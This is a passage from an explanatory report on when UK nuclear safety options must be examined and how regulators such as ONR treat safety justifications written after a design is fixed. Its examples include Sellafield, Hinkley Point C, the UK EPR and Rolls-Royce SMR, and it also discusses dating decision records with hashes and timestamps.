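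Lost rationale is one of three problems with late safety cases that Kelly lists, citing a 1996 paper by R. J. Cullen. Another is that the people writing the safety case have to argue for whatever design they receive, and may rely on probability estimates where a built-in safety feature would have been more convincing. The third is expensive redesign. When BNFL designed the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, it developed a firm proposal before its safety department looked at it. The department found serious hazards, so BNFL redesigned the plant, but it again left the safety case until it had a firm proposal, and again ran into serious problems. It reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when it included the safety case in the design requirements.

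Sellafield is good evidence that a late safety case can be expensive, but it does not show that anyone lost track of the reasons for the design. It also shows that a late review does not always approve the design, since BNFL's safety department objected twice. Kelly gives no example of lost rationale, perhaps because, as he notes, few practitioners are willing to publicise failures of late safety cases. It is still very plausible that rationale gets lost when a safety case is written late, because people easily forget why they did things.

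### Ways to prove the date

A typed date is weak evidence of when a record was written, because it can be wrong through a harmless slip, and a dishonest author can easily type a false one. The first page of Rolls-Royce SMR's 2023 ALARP chapter still has the placeholder "Month / Year" in its heading. The company says it reissued its environmental chapter in May 2024 partly to correct the revision history in the previous issue.

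Most of the stronger methods use a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has a file's old hash can therefore check whether the file has changed.

Version control software, such as Git, stores successive versions of files and calculates a hash for each version that also covers the one before. The hashes show the order of the versions and make tampering detectable. But Git takes its dates from users' own computers, which users can set to any date, and someone who controls the repository can rewrite the history and calculate new hashes. An outsider therefore needs an independent copy of an old hash, or a server log that the authors cannot edit. An investigator also needs the version that existed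 on the day of the decision, whereas Cognitect's developers exchanged links to the latest version of a record, which is convenient for daily work.

People can add entries to an append-only log but are not supposed to remove any. One way to enforce this is to calculate hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ), where rₙ is the newest record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Changing record 20 then changes every hash from h₂₀ onwards. The company can still rebuild the whole chain if nobody outside has a copy of any hash. But if an auditor copied h₅₀ last June, the company cannot secretly alter any of the first 50 records. The auditor still cannot use the log to find a record that nobody entered.

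A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved a particular text. It doesn't show that they read the text, or when they signed it, because a signer can enter an earlier date. ONR describes the normal checking process as having three steps, with an originator, a checker and an approver. It warns that further tiers can be counterproductive because they dilute individual responsibility, so adding more signatures to a decision record may make it less reliable.

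A company's own software can add the time of approval to a record. One document from Rolls-Royce SMR (2025) has a stamp on its pages showing which director approved it digitally and when, at 16:36 on 31 July 2025. This is better evidence than a typed date if the approver cannot change the clock or the stamp, but outsiders still have to trust the company's administrators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a copy, and the date it received that copy would be independent evidence.

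Depositing records with a third party, such as a regulator or an archive, makes this kind of check routine. A dated receipt shows that the text existed by then, and the third party's copy will survive if the company loses its own. Rolls-Royce SMR keeps a list of every version of every document it has submitted to the regulators, which they can compare with their own files. Depositing records works only for the documents the company sends, and it may be reluctant to hand over confidential designs. The third party also has to be independent and keep reliable records.

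A cryptographic timestamp avoids the confidentiality problem because the company sends only the hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. Years later, anyone with the original file can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The company still has to keep the file, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. Anyone relying on the timestamp also has to trust the service's clock and signing key. ONR expects design knowledge to stay available until a plant is decommissioned, which may be many decades later. Signature methods can become insecure in that time, so the archive needs to renew its timestamps before that happens.

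### What a date cannot prove

All of this shows only that a text existed by a certain date. A manager could choose the fans in January because a friend sells them, then in April write and correctly timestamp a record that looks impeccable but gives false reasons for the choice.

A team could write four records, each justifying a different option, give them all valid timestamps and later show only the one that matches what the company built. A numbered register makes this harder if the company deposits it regularly, because an outsider can then ask to see every record for a given decision.

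A timestamp also doesn't show that the decision was still open. To check that, an investigator has to compare the record with other evidence, such as contracts, purchase orders and drawings. If the company signed the record for its store on 9 April but had ordered the fans on 1 March, the record came too late. The absence of an order in March would be much weaker evidence that the managers still had an open mind.

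Dating each stage separately gives better evidence than a single date at the end. A team that timestamps its problem statement, then its list of options and then its scores has to commit to each part before it knows how the next will turn out. Anyone faking the study would have to start early and keep it up for weeks. Old drafts also help, especially if a different option was ahead in some of them. A team that is only justifying its choice has little reason to produce such drafts, though a careful one could forge them.

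### Amendments, dissent and failed assumptions

Records need updating when circumstances change, but overwriting them destroys their value as evidence. If the fan supplier reports a serious fault in 2028 and someone adds it to the uncertainties in DR-0147, a later reader would think the company knew about the fault when it chose the fans. If someone deleted a warning that now looks embarrassing, the reader would think the company hadn't known about that risk.

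When software developers replace a decision, they leave the old record in place, mark it "superseded" and can add a reference to its replacement, according to arc42. Rolls-Royce SMR freezes its reactor's reference design at regular points and uses software to record each later change and the documents affected. In either system, the company should record whether it learned something new or is correcting a mistake, since only a mistake means that the original decision was unsound when the company made it.

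Recorded dissent is useful evidence that somebody argued for an alternative at the time. It is harder to invent afterwards than a list of advantages, because the supposed dissenter can deny it. The dissenter should write the entry, since someone else's summary can reduce a strong objection to "operations raised some maintenance points", and the decision-maker should reply to it. A lack of dissent is hard to interpret, because the choice may have been obvious or people may have kept quiet for fear of the boss or of having their words read out in court.

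Assumptions need checking long after the decision. Kelly and McDermid explain in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case during the life of a system, and that engineers have to assess how each one affects the original argument, which many were finding difficult. Rolls-Royce SMR has a register of assumptions to pass on to future operators and expects them to check at each phase, such as commissioning, that the assumptions behind the design still apply.

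A check at each phase may come years after an assumption has failed, so it is better to decide in advance what would reopen the decision and to name someone to watch for it. The triggers in DR-0147 are the points at which the ALARP calculation would make option A compulsory. At £17m, A would cost only £4m more than B, which is within the limit. If A turned out to prevent £4m more harm than B, the limit would rise to £8m, which is the current difference in price. A high risk to the public would also make A compulsory, as in the earlier example.

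These triggers are most useful before the company orders the fans, because once they are installed, it could use the cost of replacing them as an excuse not to switch to a stack. DR-0147 therefore sets a deadline for the failure data that falls before the order.

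## When must safety options be examined if they are still to be open?

A safety option stays open until the company makes a commitment that would be expensive or impossible to undo. For cooling in the waste store, that commitment is the order for the fans. Other options close earlier or later, so a company that wants a real choice has to identify the commitment that closes each option and compare the options before making it.

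### How options close as a design develops

In its guide on design safety, ONR describes a typical sequence of design stages and the safety reports that go with them. The table applies these stages to the waste store, using invented commitments.

| Stage | Commitment by the company | What becomes hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inception and initial brief | Announces a site and an opening date | The location, and any design that takes longer to build |
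| Feasibility studies and optioneering | Pays a ventilation firm to develop the fan design | The cooling method, though switching is still fairly cheap |
| Conceptual design, then a preliminary safety report | Fixes the site layout and the height of the building | The space for a stack, and the distance to other buildings |
| Scheme design, then a design freeze | Orders the fans | The number and size of the fans |
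| Detailed design, then another freeze and a pre-construction safety report | Signs the building contract | Wall thicknesses and duct routes |

Managers who have publicly promised an opening date have a reason to turn down any option that would delay it, even if that option is still physically possible. Orders for long-lead parts, which take years to make, can close an option well before the stage at which it would usually close. If the fans took three years to make and the company ordered them during conceptual design, it would have settled the cooling method before anyone had written a safety report.

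Both safety reports in the sequence come after the design work they cover. A company has normally frozen the detailed design by the time it produces the pre-construction safety report, and ONR acknowledges that this makes changes difficult because of the time and cost involved. ONR therefore wants the safety case authors and the designers to work together throughout, and it expects the greatest benefit from eliminating hazards at the early concept stage.

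### Judging safety before there is a design to analyse

Options are hard to assess early because a detailed risk analysis needs a detailed design. Stephens and Round give an example from an oil and gas project, where engineers had to choose a fluid to carry waste heat from power generation to the hydrocarbon process. The candidates included steam, pressurised water, oils and glycols, which differ in pressure, toxicity and flammability. The usual ALARP assessment requires a detailed process design, which the engineers could not produce until they had chosen the fluid. A late assessment would probably also have concentrated on the much larger risk of hydrocarbon fires and explosions, and the fluid's hazards might never have come up.

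The project tried a simpler procedure. Whenever engineers chose between options, they asked whether the options differed significantly in safety and whether they had picked the inherently safest one. If they hadn't, they had to justify their choice. The options and the argument went into a register, and only 11% of the entries needed detailed assessment. The design engineers, not the safety team, flagged about 70% of the decisions. The project had adopted the inherently safest option wherever Stephens and Round could tell which one it was.

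Stephens and Round also compared the pilot with two projects that had assessed ALARP in more traditional ways, and found that the pilot adopted more inherently safer features. This is weak evidence for the procedure, because the pilot was at an earlier stage of engineering and would have had more options open anyway. They concede that a fully controlled comparison is impossible, and Round worked for the company that ran the pilot.

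In almost all cases, the pilot's ALARP assessment confirmed what the engineers' own studies had already recommended. The engineers may have considered safety from the start, as the procedure intended, or the assessment may have ratified their choices, and the results would look the same either way. But the heating fluid example shows that a rough comparison made in time can cover hazards that a thorough one would reach too late.

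### Who can stop the work

Whether a hold point can stop work depends on the power to enforce it. Companies have their own project gates, where managers decide whether to release money or start the next phase. Regulators also review designs and give advice without stopping work. On a nuclear site, ONR can make its agreement a condition of proceeding. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two kinds of power for doing this. "Primary" powers come directly from the site licence, while "derived" powers come from the company's own procedures for complying with it, in which the company gives ONR the right to hold work.

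| Type of check | Who lets the work proceed | If the company carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Company gate | Its managers or board | Mainly an internal matter |
| Advisory review | Nobody, since work does not stop | No breach, but the regulator may object later |
| Hold point under derived powers | ONR, by formal letter, email or agreed minutes | Not in itself an offence, but ONR can turn to its primary powers |
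| Hold point under primary powers | ONR, by a formal consent | A criminal offence |

Breaching a licence condition can carry penalties including an unlimited fine and prison, according to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). Company gates and legal duties are also less distinct than the table suggests. The licence requires the company to implement its own arrangements for controlling construction, so skipping a gate in those arrangements could arguably breach the licence even where ONR had no hold point.

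Four standard licence conditions create most of these powers. The wording is in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

- Condition 19 covers construction. The licensee (the company that holds the licence) must divide the work into stages where appropriate. If ONR so specifies, the licensee may not start, or move from one stage to the next, without ONR's consent. ONR can also order it to halt, and it then needs consent to restart.
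- Condition 20 covers changes to the design during construction. The licensee must classify them by their importance to safety, and ONR can require consent for each stage of a change.
- Condition 21 covers commissioning, which means testing the plant and bringing it into service. Normal operation has to wait until the licensee has considered the test results and a safety case that takes account of modifications since construction began.
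- Condition 22 applies similar controls to modifications and experiments on existing plant.

ONR rarely uses the strongest form of control. *LC19*, its March 2026 inspection guide to condition 19, says that ONR regulates most construction permissions through derived powers.

ONR can hold up construction for nuclear safety even when the arrival of radioactive material is years away. One of its reasons is to prevent "the foreclosure of options". If it waited until fuel arrived, what had been built would already rule out many of the safer designs.

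But even these hold points come late. The earliest of the typical ones ONR lists in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) is the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. The company should have a pre-construction safety report by then, so it has normally frozen the detailed design. Before this hold point, the protection comes from the company's own gates and from regulators' advice, including the voluntary Generic Design Assessment.

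### The foundations at Hinkley Point C

NNB GenCo, a company led by EDF, is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. When it received its site licence in 2012, the first construction consent was more than three years away. ONR and the company therefore agreed on an extra review in 2014, which did not hold up any work. ONR used the review to tell the company where the design and safety case needed attention. Among other things, it asked the company to show that unfinished parts of the design would not undermine the structures to be built first.

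Those structures were the technical galleries, which are mostly underground and carry services such as cooling water and electricity. ONR (2017) described them as relatively straightforward, but they limit where other buildings can go and how large the pipes inside them can be. Inspectors therefore checked whether there was room for more cooling water if later studies showed it was needed, and whether the galleries would constrain the site layout.

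NNB GenCo's first submission was not good enough on external hazards, civil engineering, or radioactive waste and decommissioning. The company supplied further justification, and ONR gave its consent in March 2017. So the inspectors were prepared to reject a safety argument. But the company resolved the problem with better arguments, which leaves open whether the design was sound all along or the company had become better at defending it.

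The next consent covered the raft, a cross-shaped concrete slab of about 6,800 square metres under the first reactor. It supports the reactor building, the fuel building and four buildings for electrical and safety equipment, and is typically 4 metres thick under the reactor. Pouring it would fix the buildings' structural limits and response to earthquakes, and some of their space and access.

ONR (2018) asked whether the raft would rule out options that the company might later need to reduce risks to ALARP, for instance if safety studies showed that a system had to be bigger. The specialists found that some risk remained but judged it acceptably small for that point in the project. They also accepted that the company would confirm some design inputs only after construction. This is reasonable for a project of this size, but it means that a hold point can limit the loss of options without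 preventing it.

The main safety report did not sufficiently justify the raft, so NNB GenCo wrote a supplementary one. Its nuclear safety committee discussed the hold point on 9 October 2018, an internal panel reviewed the evidence on 17 October, and the board approved the release on 2 November. The company then asked for consent, which ONR announced on 23 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete*.

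The first draft of ONR's assessment report is dated 10 October, before the panel had met or the company had formally applied. This was not improper, since inspectors had been examining the design for years and could still have changed the draft. But it means the formal application came near the end of the review, so anyone who wants to know whether the hold point affected the design has to look at what inspectors challenged in the months and years before it.

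### A hold point after the choice

A later hold point at Hinkley, for installing the first reactor pressure vessel, had a different purpose. By then it was no longer realistic to choose a different vessel, because the manufacturer had already built this one, a steel container for the core weighing almost 500 tonnes, in France. It left the factory in November 2022, about two years before NNB GenCo installed it.

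In *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), ONR explains that it would probably not have required formal consent for the lifting risks alone. It wanted confidence in the vessel's quality, partly because of irregularities in a steel supplier's manufacturing records, and to publish the basis for that confidence.

Before the company assembled its evidence, it wrote down what it would need to show, which helps guard against retrospective justification. Its internal panel considered a list of expectations in April 2023, and the company settled a revised version that October. The panel reviewed the evidence for 26 expectations in July and August 2024. Setting the expectations first is the same safeguard as fixing the weights in an options study before anyone scores the options.

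However, some requirements could still be deferred. ONR had listed 64 findings from its generic assessment of the reactor to be closed by installation, but it agreed to defer 15 because the relevant work was due later. When NNB GenCo applied for consent, it also had 12 actions of its own to finish before the vessel could leave its store. Deferrals like these are often sensible, but each one needs a recorded reason. Otherwise, a company could pass any hold point by deferring the difficult items to the next one.

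For the second reactor's vessel, ONR used its flexible approach instead of a formal consent. It carried out a single readiness inspection and found no shortfalls (*Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*, 2026). The design had been chosen long before in both cases, so the lighter process removed little that would have kept options open.

### Fixing an early date offshore

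Offshore law links the timing of the regulator's comments to a much earlier commitment, the field development plan, which sets out how a company intends to exploit a field. The *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* cover oil and gas installations in British waters. Regulation 15 requires a company planning a new production installation to send the regulator a design notification before it submits the plan.

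The company has to send the notification early enough to take account, in both the design and the safety case, of anything the regulator raises within three months. If it would need two months to rework the design, for example, it should send the notification at least five months before it sends the plan. Licence condition 19 contains no equivalent requirement for the concept stage of a nuclear plant.

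The company must submit the notification early enough to act on the regulator's comments, but it can disagree with them because the notification is not an application for consent. Disagreeing is risky, though, since the company cannot operate the installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The notification also gives the regulator a dated record of the design from before the development plan.

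### Immature designs, frozen designs and money already spent

Early review can waste everyone's time with detailed questions about obvious gaps that a concept's designers are about to fill. ONR tells its inspectors to balance the influence they gain from early advice against the disruption they may cause, and warns them not to give the impression that they have approved a design. A company that mistook an encouraging meeting for approval could later use it as a reason not to look at alternatives.

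ONR limits early meetings to specific outcomes agreed in advance. It considers them most useful when a company seems likely to close off options, depart from relevant good practice or do too little optioneering. Inspectors may also read a mature draft of a safety submission, but they should give no formal feedback until the company's last internal committee has cleared it. Waiting protects ONR's independence, but by then the company is committed to its argument. Advice on which options to examine therefore has to come well before there is a draft.

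But a freeze can discourage changes that safety requires. ONR says a freeze should not bar all changes, and that resisting changes because they look difficult harms safety. Late changes are possible. While NNB GenCo was preparing to pour the raft at Hinkley, it also asked to make three sets of changes in its most significant category, including a redesign of the ventilation and chilled water systems in the safeguard buildings. ONR's assessors had no objection, even though some of the supporting evidence would arrive only after the pour.

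Even so, a freeze favours the existing design, because an engineer who wants a change has to write a formal justification, while those who oppose it need not write anything. A company could reduce this bias by recording its reasons for rejecting changes as well as for accepting them.

The hardest problem is financial commitment, because a company can formally pass every gate after its contracts have settled which option it will build. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C gets go-ahead for construction* dates the deal for a Chinese company to take a third of the £18 billion project to October 2015, 17 months before ONR's first construction consent. The project was for two reactors of a particular design, and it is hard to imagine a decision about concrete reopening that choice. ONR had examined the reactor before the deal, accepting the generic design in 2012, but a project without such a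 review would have had no comparable protection.

Spending may also influence the regulator. ONR can grant permission even if a company has not shown that risks are ALARP, when the shortfall is small enough that refusal would be disproportionate. It then works with the company to correct the shortfall. The more a company has spent, the more a delay costs and the more disproportionate a refusal may seem. ONR guards against this by first judging whether the risks are ALARP, without considering the company's circumstances, and by recording that judgement separately from its judgement of whether refusal would be disproportionate.

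That helps a reader see why ONR gave permission, but it does not reopen an option that a contract has closed. The review has to come before the contract if the option is still to be open.

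## What do UK nuclear regulators accept when the design already exists?

Reactor designs often reach British regulators with their main choices already made, sometimes in another country and under different rules. If the designers never applied the ALARP test, the company has no original ALARP reasoning to show, so the regulators accept an explanation written later, within limits. They mostly do this in Generic Design Assessment (GDA), usually before anyone is licensed to build the reactor at a particular site.

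### How GDA works

GDA grew out of the government's 2006 Energy Review, and the first assessments began in 2007. ONR assesses safety and security, and the environmental regulators assess environmental protection. The requesting party is the company that submits the design, normally the firm that sells the reactor. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the process into three steps.

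| Step | What happens | Indicative time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | ONR and the company agree the scope and timetable, and the company identifies where it falls short of British expectations | 12 months |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | ONR looks for "showstoppers" that could rule out the design | 12 months |
| 3. Detailed assessment | ONR examines samples of the safety and security cases in detail | 24 months |

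The requesting party pays ONR's costs, writes a generic safety case, publishes detailed information and invites public comments. Before each step, it must review its own readiness, with some form of internal challenge, and ONR then does its own readiness review. If ONR finds serious deficiencies, it can refuse to start the next step until the requesting party has dealt with them.

The company also has to look for improvements. Under ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the technical guidance for GDA, a requesting party that finds a further reasonably practicable measure should start changing the design without waiting for ONR to tell it to. Otherwise a company could treat any improvement that ONR did not suggest as unnecessary.

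If ONR is satisfied at the end of Step 3, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation valid for ten years. If significant but solvable problems remain, it can issue an interim confirmation, and the company has to solve those problems before nuclear safety-related construction can begin. ONR passes less serious matters to the future operator as "assessment findings". A company can also stop after Step 2 and receive a statement of ONR's views so far.

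GDA is voluntary, and its results are not legally binding. But ONR will not reassess the same parts of the safety case for a particular site unless something relevant has changed. If ONR accepts an ALARP argument in GDA, it might therefore not examine that argument again before construction, so it matters how much ONR demands the first time.

Because designers keep working during an assessment that takes years, the regulators need to know which version they are assessing. The company therefore fixes a design reference point, the state of the design on a given date. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ONR's assessment of the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, mostly covered the design as it stood in March 2024, while the vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi, continued to develop it for projects abroad. Step 2 of the assessment began that December, nine months later.

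A design reference point is good evidence of what the design was on a particular date, but not of why the company chose it. It helps prevent retrospective justification mainly by separating old choices from new ones. If a pump appears in the design only after the reference point, the company cannot easily claim that it chose the pump years earlier.

In GDA, ONR also wants to see designs early, when they are easy to change, but mature enough that its inspectors do not become part of the company's design team. It may decline to assess a proposal that is too immature. This protects ONR's independence, but it means the company has to rule out some design options before the design qualifies for a full assessment.

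### What a company may explain afterwards

ONR's technical guidance accepts that the design may already exist. It says requesting parties should have made their fundamental design choices before entering GDA, "not necessarily taking explicit cognisance of the ALARP principle", and that parts of the design may have evolved from plants that have run for many years. ONR does not expect requesting parties to repeat their design work and analysis using a new method based on ALARP.

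In return, the company has to supply a "narrative and justification" for its significant choices. It should explain how it made them, what factors it considered, and how the final design is consistent with ALARP.

The first two parts are history, and the third is a judgement about the design as it now stands. An engineer who joined the company last month could honestly write the third part by comparing the design with current standards and looking for improvements. But the same engineer would need old documents or the memories of people who were there to describe how the company chose the design in 1995. The guidance does not say the company must produce documents from the time. A requesting party could therefore meet the wording with a plausible story, unless an inspector asked for the evidence behind it.

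ONR has a stricter rule for new and continuing design work. The company needs established procedures for considering several options, identifying the reasonably practicable option or combination of options with the greatest safety benefit, and showing its reasoning.

Suppose a company buys a foreign design for the waste store in the earlier examples, and the design already has two sets of fans. The company can explain afterwards why the designers chose fans, and it doesn't have to run a new comparison between fans and a stack. But if it decides to add an emergency power supply during the assessment, it has to compare several options, such as batteries, a diesel generator or a second grid connection, and show why it chose the winner.

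Making the company redo the old study as well would probably produce worse evidence, because everyone involved would know which design had to win, and the company might already have sold it to customers elsewhere. The new study would look like optioneering and have a genuine date, but it would be a more expensive form of retrospective justification. An inspector would learn much more from a frank account in which the company admits that it chose the fans mainly because its factory made them.

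ONR excuses the company from repeating the old analysis, but the company must still show that the present design meets the ALARP test, in many areas by comparing it with relevant good practice. It must also change the design if a reasonably practicable improvement is found.

The remaining weakness is that the company can argue that a measure costs too much today, even if it would have been cheap in 1995. This part of ONR's guidance has no equivalent of the railway rule on late costs. That rule would in any case be hard to apply to designers who were following another country's law and had no plans to build in Britain.

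### The UK EPR's account of its own history

The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, provides an example of such a narrative. EDF and the French reactor builder AREVA submitted the UK version in the first round of GDA, and ONR completed the assessment in 2012. AREVA NP and EDF's pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012), has a chapter called "EPR Design Optioneering" that covers choices French and German designers made between 1987 and 2006. The companies produced the first issue in April 2008, when EPRs were already under construction in Finland and France.

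AREVA NP and EDF acknowledge that the designers did not formally apply ALARP, but write that the way they optimised the design was "closely analogous" to it. The chapter covers plant size, the containment building, protection against molten fuel, and radiation doses. It gives most space to passive safety features, which British guidance prefers and which rely more on gravity or natural circulation than on pumps.

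The designers judged passive features on simplicity of design, simplicity of operation, safety and cost. They adopted several, including a large area where molten fuel would spread out and cool. They rejected about twenty, and the chapter describes ten of these, including the five in the table.

| Rejected feature | What it would have done | Main reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condenser | Remove heat through the steam generators using little electrical power | Not simple or cost-effective enough |
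| Elevated water pools | Feed the steam generators by gravity during a power cut | The pools would be hard to protect from earthquakes |
| Flooded reactor pit | Cool the reactor vessel from outside to keep molten fuel in it | The reactor is too powerful for this to work |
| Passive sump cooler | Remove heat after a coolant leak by natural circulation | Unacceptable cost, because it needs a height difference of at least 20 metres |
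| Containment condensers | Remove heat after a severe accident without sending radioactive water outside the containment | Uncertain performance, possible build-up of hydrogen and lack of space |

Some of this reads like the record of a real choice between options. For the containment condensers, the companies set out a major advantage of the rejected option as well as its drawbacks. They also describe how designs changed. The designers first planned a partial composite lining for the containment, tested it on a large mock-up, and switched to steel partly because of the results. They enlarged the containment from 75,000 to 80,000 cubic metres to keep hydrogen less concentrated, and replaced a planned layer of zirconia under the molten fuel area with concrete. Someone inventing a justification would have little reason to include abandoned plans, and an inspector could ask for the test reports.

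The chapter is weaker as an argument for ALARP. The designers adopted a passive feature only if it offered "clear safety and economic advantages", whereas ALARP allows a safety measure to be rejected only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A feature that cost £6m and prevented £5m of harm would fail the designers' criterion but easily pass the British test.

The safety condenser is the clearest example. AREVA NP and EDF accept that it could have reduced the release of radioactivity if a steam generator tube broke, but they say it was neither simple nor cost-effective enough. They give no cost for it or for any of the other nine features, so a reader cannot tell whether the cost was grossly disproportionate or only higher than the designers wanted. The chapter does not show by the British standard that the condenser deserved rejection, though it may well have, because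 complexity can create dangers of its own.

The order of the decisions also matters. The designers first chose a large reactor, partly because larger units are more economical. They later rejected the flooded reactor pit because the EPR was too powerful, and its size also counted against passive cooling of the containment from outside. Both rejections were sound engineering once the size was fixed, but a partly economic choice had already removed two safety options, and the discussion of plant size does not mention them. Even an honest study of the flooded pit alone could not have revealed this.

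The companies also seem to have shaped the history for British readers. They write that the designers required proven technology "in accordance with the HSE Guidance". French and German engineers probably did not take this criterion from a British regulator. More likely, whoever wrote the chapter noticed that an existing criterion agreed with British guidance and added the reference. The reference is harmless if the designers did apply the criterion, but it makes the original process look closer to ALARP than it was.

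The argument on workers' radiation doses has a different gap, because it shows an improvement on older plants but not that nothing more could reasonably be done. The companies predicted a collective dose (the total for all workers) of 0.345 person-sieverts a year for each reactor, just under their target of 0.35 and about a fifth below the 0.44 achieved by the best French reactor. They conclude that the design meets ALARP principles for workers in normal operation, but ONR's 2019 guidance says that meeting a numerical limit is not a sufficient reason to stop looking for improvements.

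A late review could still change the EPR. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators publicly objected that its control systems were too closely connected to its safety systems. For the UK version, the companies agreed to add a backup safety system that does not rely on computers. This was a significant addition, but it did not change the basic reactor. A regulator can get another layer of protection added to a finished design much more easily than it can reopen a choice, such as the reactor's size, on which hundreds of others depend.

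### Starting from an existing plant

The UK HPR1000 had an even more definite starting point, because its reference plant, Unit 3 at Fangchenggang, was already under construction in China. The Chinese company CGN and its partners, including EDF, entered the design for GDA in 2017 and completed the process in 2022. Nobody could sensibly ask CGN to choose its basic reactor again, so the questions for GDA were where the design fell short of British expectations and what the company could reasonably change.

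An existing plant shows that the design can be built, and once running, it produces data on faults, maintenance and radiation doses that no paper study can match. But it also lets the company resist any proposed change by saying that the reference plant does without it. The plant's record may be a good reason to expect a component to work, but it doesn't answer ONR's question about what more could be done.

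British assessment appears to change finished designs to some extent. In its 2019 guidance, ONR reports that every previous requesting party had to change how it classified equipment by importance to safety, which affects the engineering standards the equipment has to meet. Companies that started with the two-tier system common in the United States had to make the biggest changes. ONR says companies modified their schemes and the associated designs for reactor faults without too much difficulty, but fuel handling, cranes and radioactive waste facilities needed more attention.

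This suggests that the concession works best for shortcomings a company can fix by raising a standard or adding equipment. It offers less protection where the safer alternative would have been a different design concept.

### Copying a plant that ONR has already accepted

ONR goes further for replication, its term for building the same design again in Britain. Its October 2025 guide to ALARP lets a company use the previous plant, as built, as a template for the next one, generally without reopening ALARP arguments that the company has already justified. The overall nuclear risk must be low, the time between the plants must be reasonable, and the company must make a suitable case.

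The company still has to demonstrate ALARP for the new plant. It has to take account of differences between the sites and lessons from building and operating the earlier plant, and these may require changes. ONR has applied this approach to Sizewell C in Suffolk, where the developers are copying Hinkley Point C.

Replication has safety benefits. Builders make fewer mistakes the second time, operators can share training and spare parts, and when one plant has a fault, staff at the others know to look for it. A small improvement to the second plant could reduce safety overall if it introduces unfamiliar equipment. Reopening every argument would also give opponents of a project repeated opportunities to delay it.

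But replication can carry an old justification into new plants. Sizewell C inherits choices from Hinkley Point C, which inherited many from the EPR, whose designers settled the main ones between 1987 and 2006. If the original reasons for a choice were weak, each copy makes the choice look better established without adding any reasons. A good record for the first British plant is therefore more important, since ONR generally won't ask for a new argument later.

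The number of reactors built to the same design can also change the result of the ALARP test. Suppose a safety improvement costs £40m to design and test, plus £2m to install in each reactor, and prevents £1m of harm at each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £10m per reactor.

| Reactors | Total cost | Most the company must spend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £42m | £10m | Excused |
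| 3 | £46m | £30m | Excused |
| 5 | £50m | £50m | On the line |
| 8 | £56m | £80m | Required |

A company that expects to build eight reactors should therefore make the improvement before building the first. If it judges each order separately, it will reject the improvement eight times, and each calculation will be correct on its own. The error could go unnoticed as the design is replicated, because the company would not normally reopen the first rejection. The decision record for a standard design should state how many reactors the company assumed, and the company should reopen the decision if orders pass the number at which the result changes.

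### A reactor designed during its assessment

Rolls-Royce SMR has been developing its small modular reactor alongside GDA, so much of its work falls under the stricter rule for new design. The company also has a formal method for comparing options and the decision record template described earlier. It should therefore be at least as able as any other company to give regulators contemporaneous reasoning.

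When Step 2 ended in July 2024, ONR considered the company's optioneering method sound but found that the company had made limited use of relevant good practice and operating experience. It also found gaps between the engineers designing the plant and the staff preparing its safety case, and a shortfall in conventional safety (ordinary workplace dangers such as falls and heavy lifting), where the company had already made key decisions.

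Even a good template can fail because of these problems. A team that knows little about how similar plants have performed may complete every section and still omit the best option. If the safety case staff are not involved when the engineers choose, they have to work out the safety argument afterwards, and Kelly thought reasons get lost this way.

The conventional safety finding is perhaps the most instructive, because Rolls-Royce SMR was still designing its reactor. Britain's construction safety regulations apply from the concept stage, and designers are supposed to reduce construction risks while they can still change the layout. Rolls-Royce SMR could plausibly have followed its method for nuclear safety and still ruled out ways of protecting builders. To treat a decision as properly examined, a company must have compared options and considered each important kind of risk before it chose.

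Step 3 had produced no outcome by early December 2026. World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment* gave August 2026 as the expected end of the whole process. ONR's summary of Step 2 gave December 2026, after a 29-month Step 3. By March 2026 the target was 2027, according to a minister's House of Lords answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Environment Agency* (2026). The design was still in Step 3 in July, and the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) gives February 2027 as the launch date for the public consultation.

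The company has been making commitments in the meantime. In April 2026, it signed a contract with the state-owned Great British Energy – Nuclear to begin site-specific design for three reactors at Wylfa in north Wales. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that in November the construction firm Skanska completed a demonstration pedestal for the bearings that will protect the reactor buildings from earthquakes.

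Neither commitment is improper, and a prototype can reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix. The final investment decision for Wylfa is not due until 2029, so most of the spending should come after the assessment. The Environment Agency also reports that Rolls-Royce SMR is including an option for indirect cooling, which would use less water and might allow inland sites. Including the option in the design keeps it available, which is more useful than explaining later why the company can no longer adopt it. But site design and factory development will gradually make other changes more expensive, and a regulatory finding in 2027 will have to be weighed against that work.

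### The case that regulators demand too much

Many people in government and industry think the greater danger is too much justification. In February 2025, the government announced the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. Its final report that November called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Earlier sections covered this review's criticisms of long safety cases and the gross disproportion test.

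The Taskforce's central finding, as ONR acknowledges in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), was that the regulatory system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Regulators sometimes duplicated one another's work, and a tendency towards caution had developed. Delay also causes harm that is not included in any single safety case, since a country without a new nuclear station has to get its electricity some other way.

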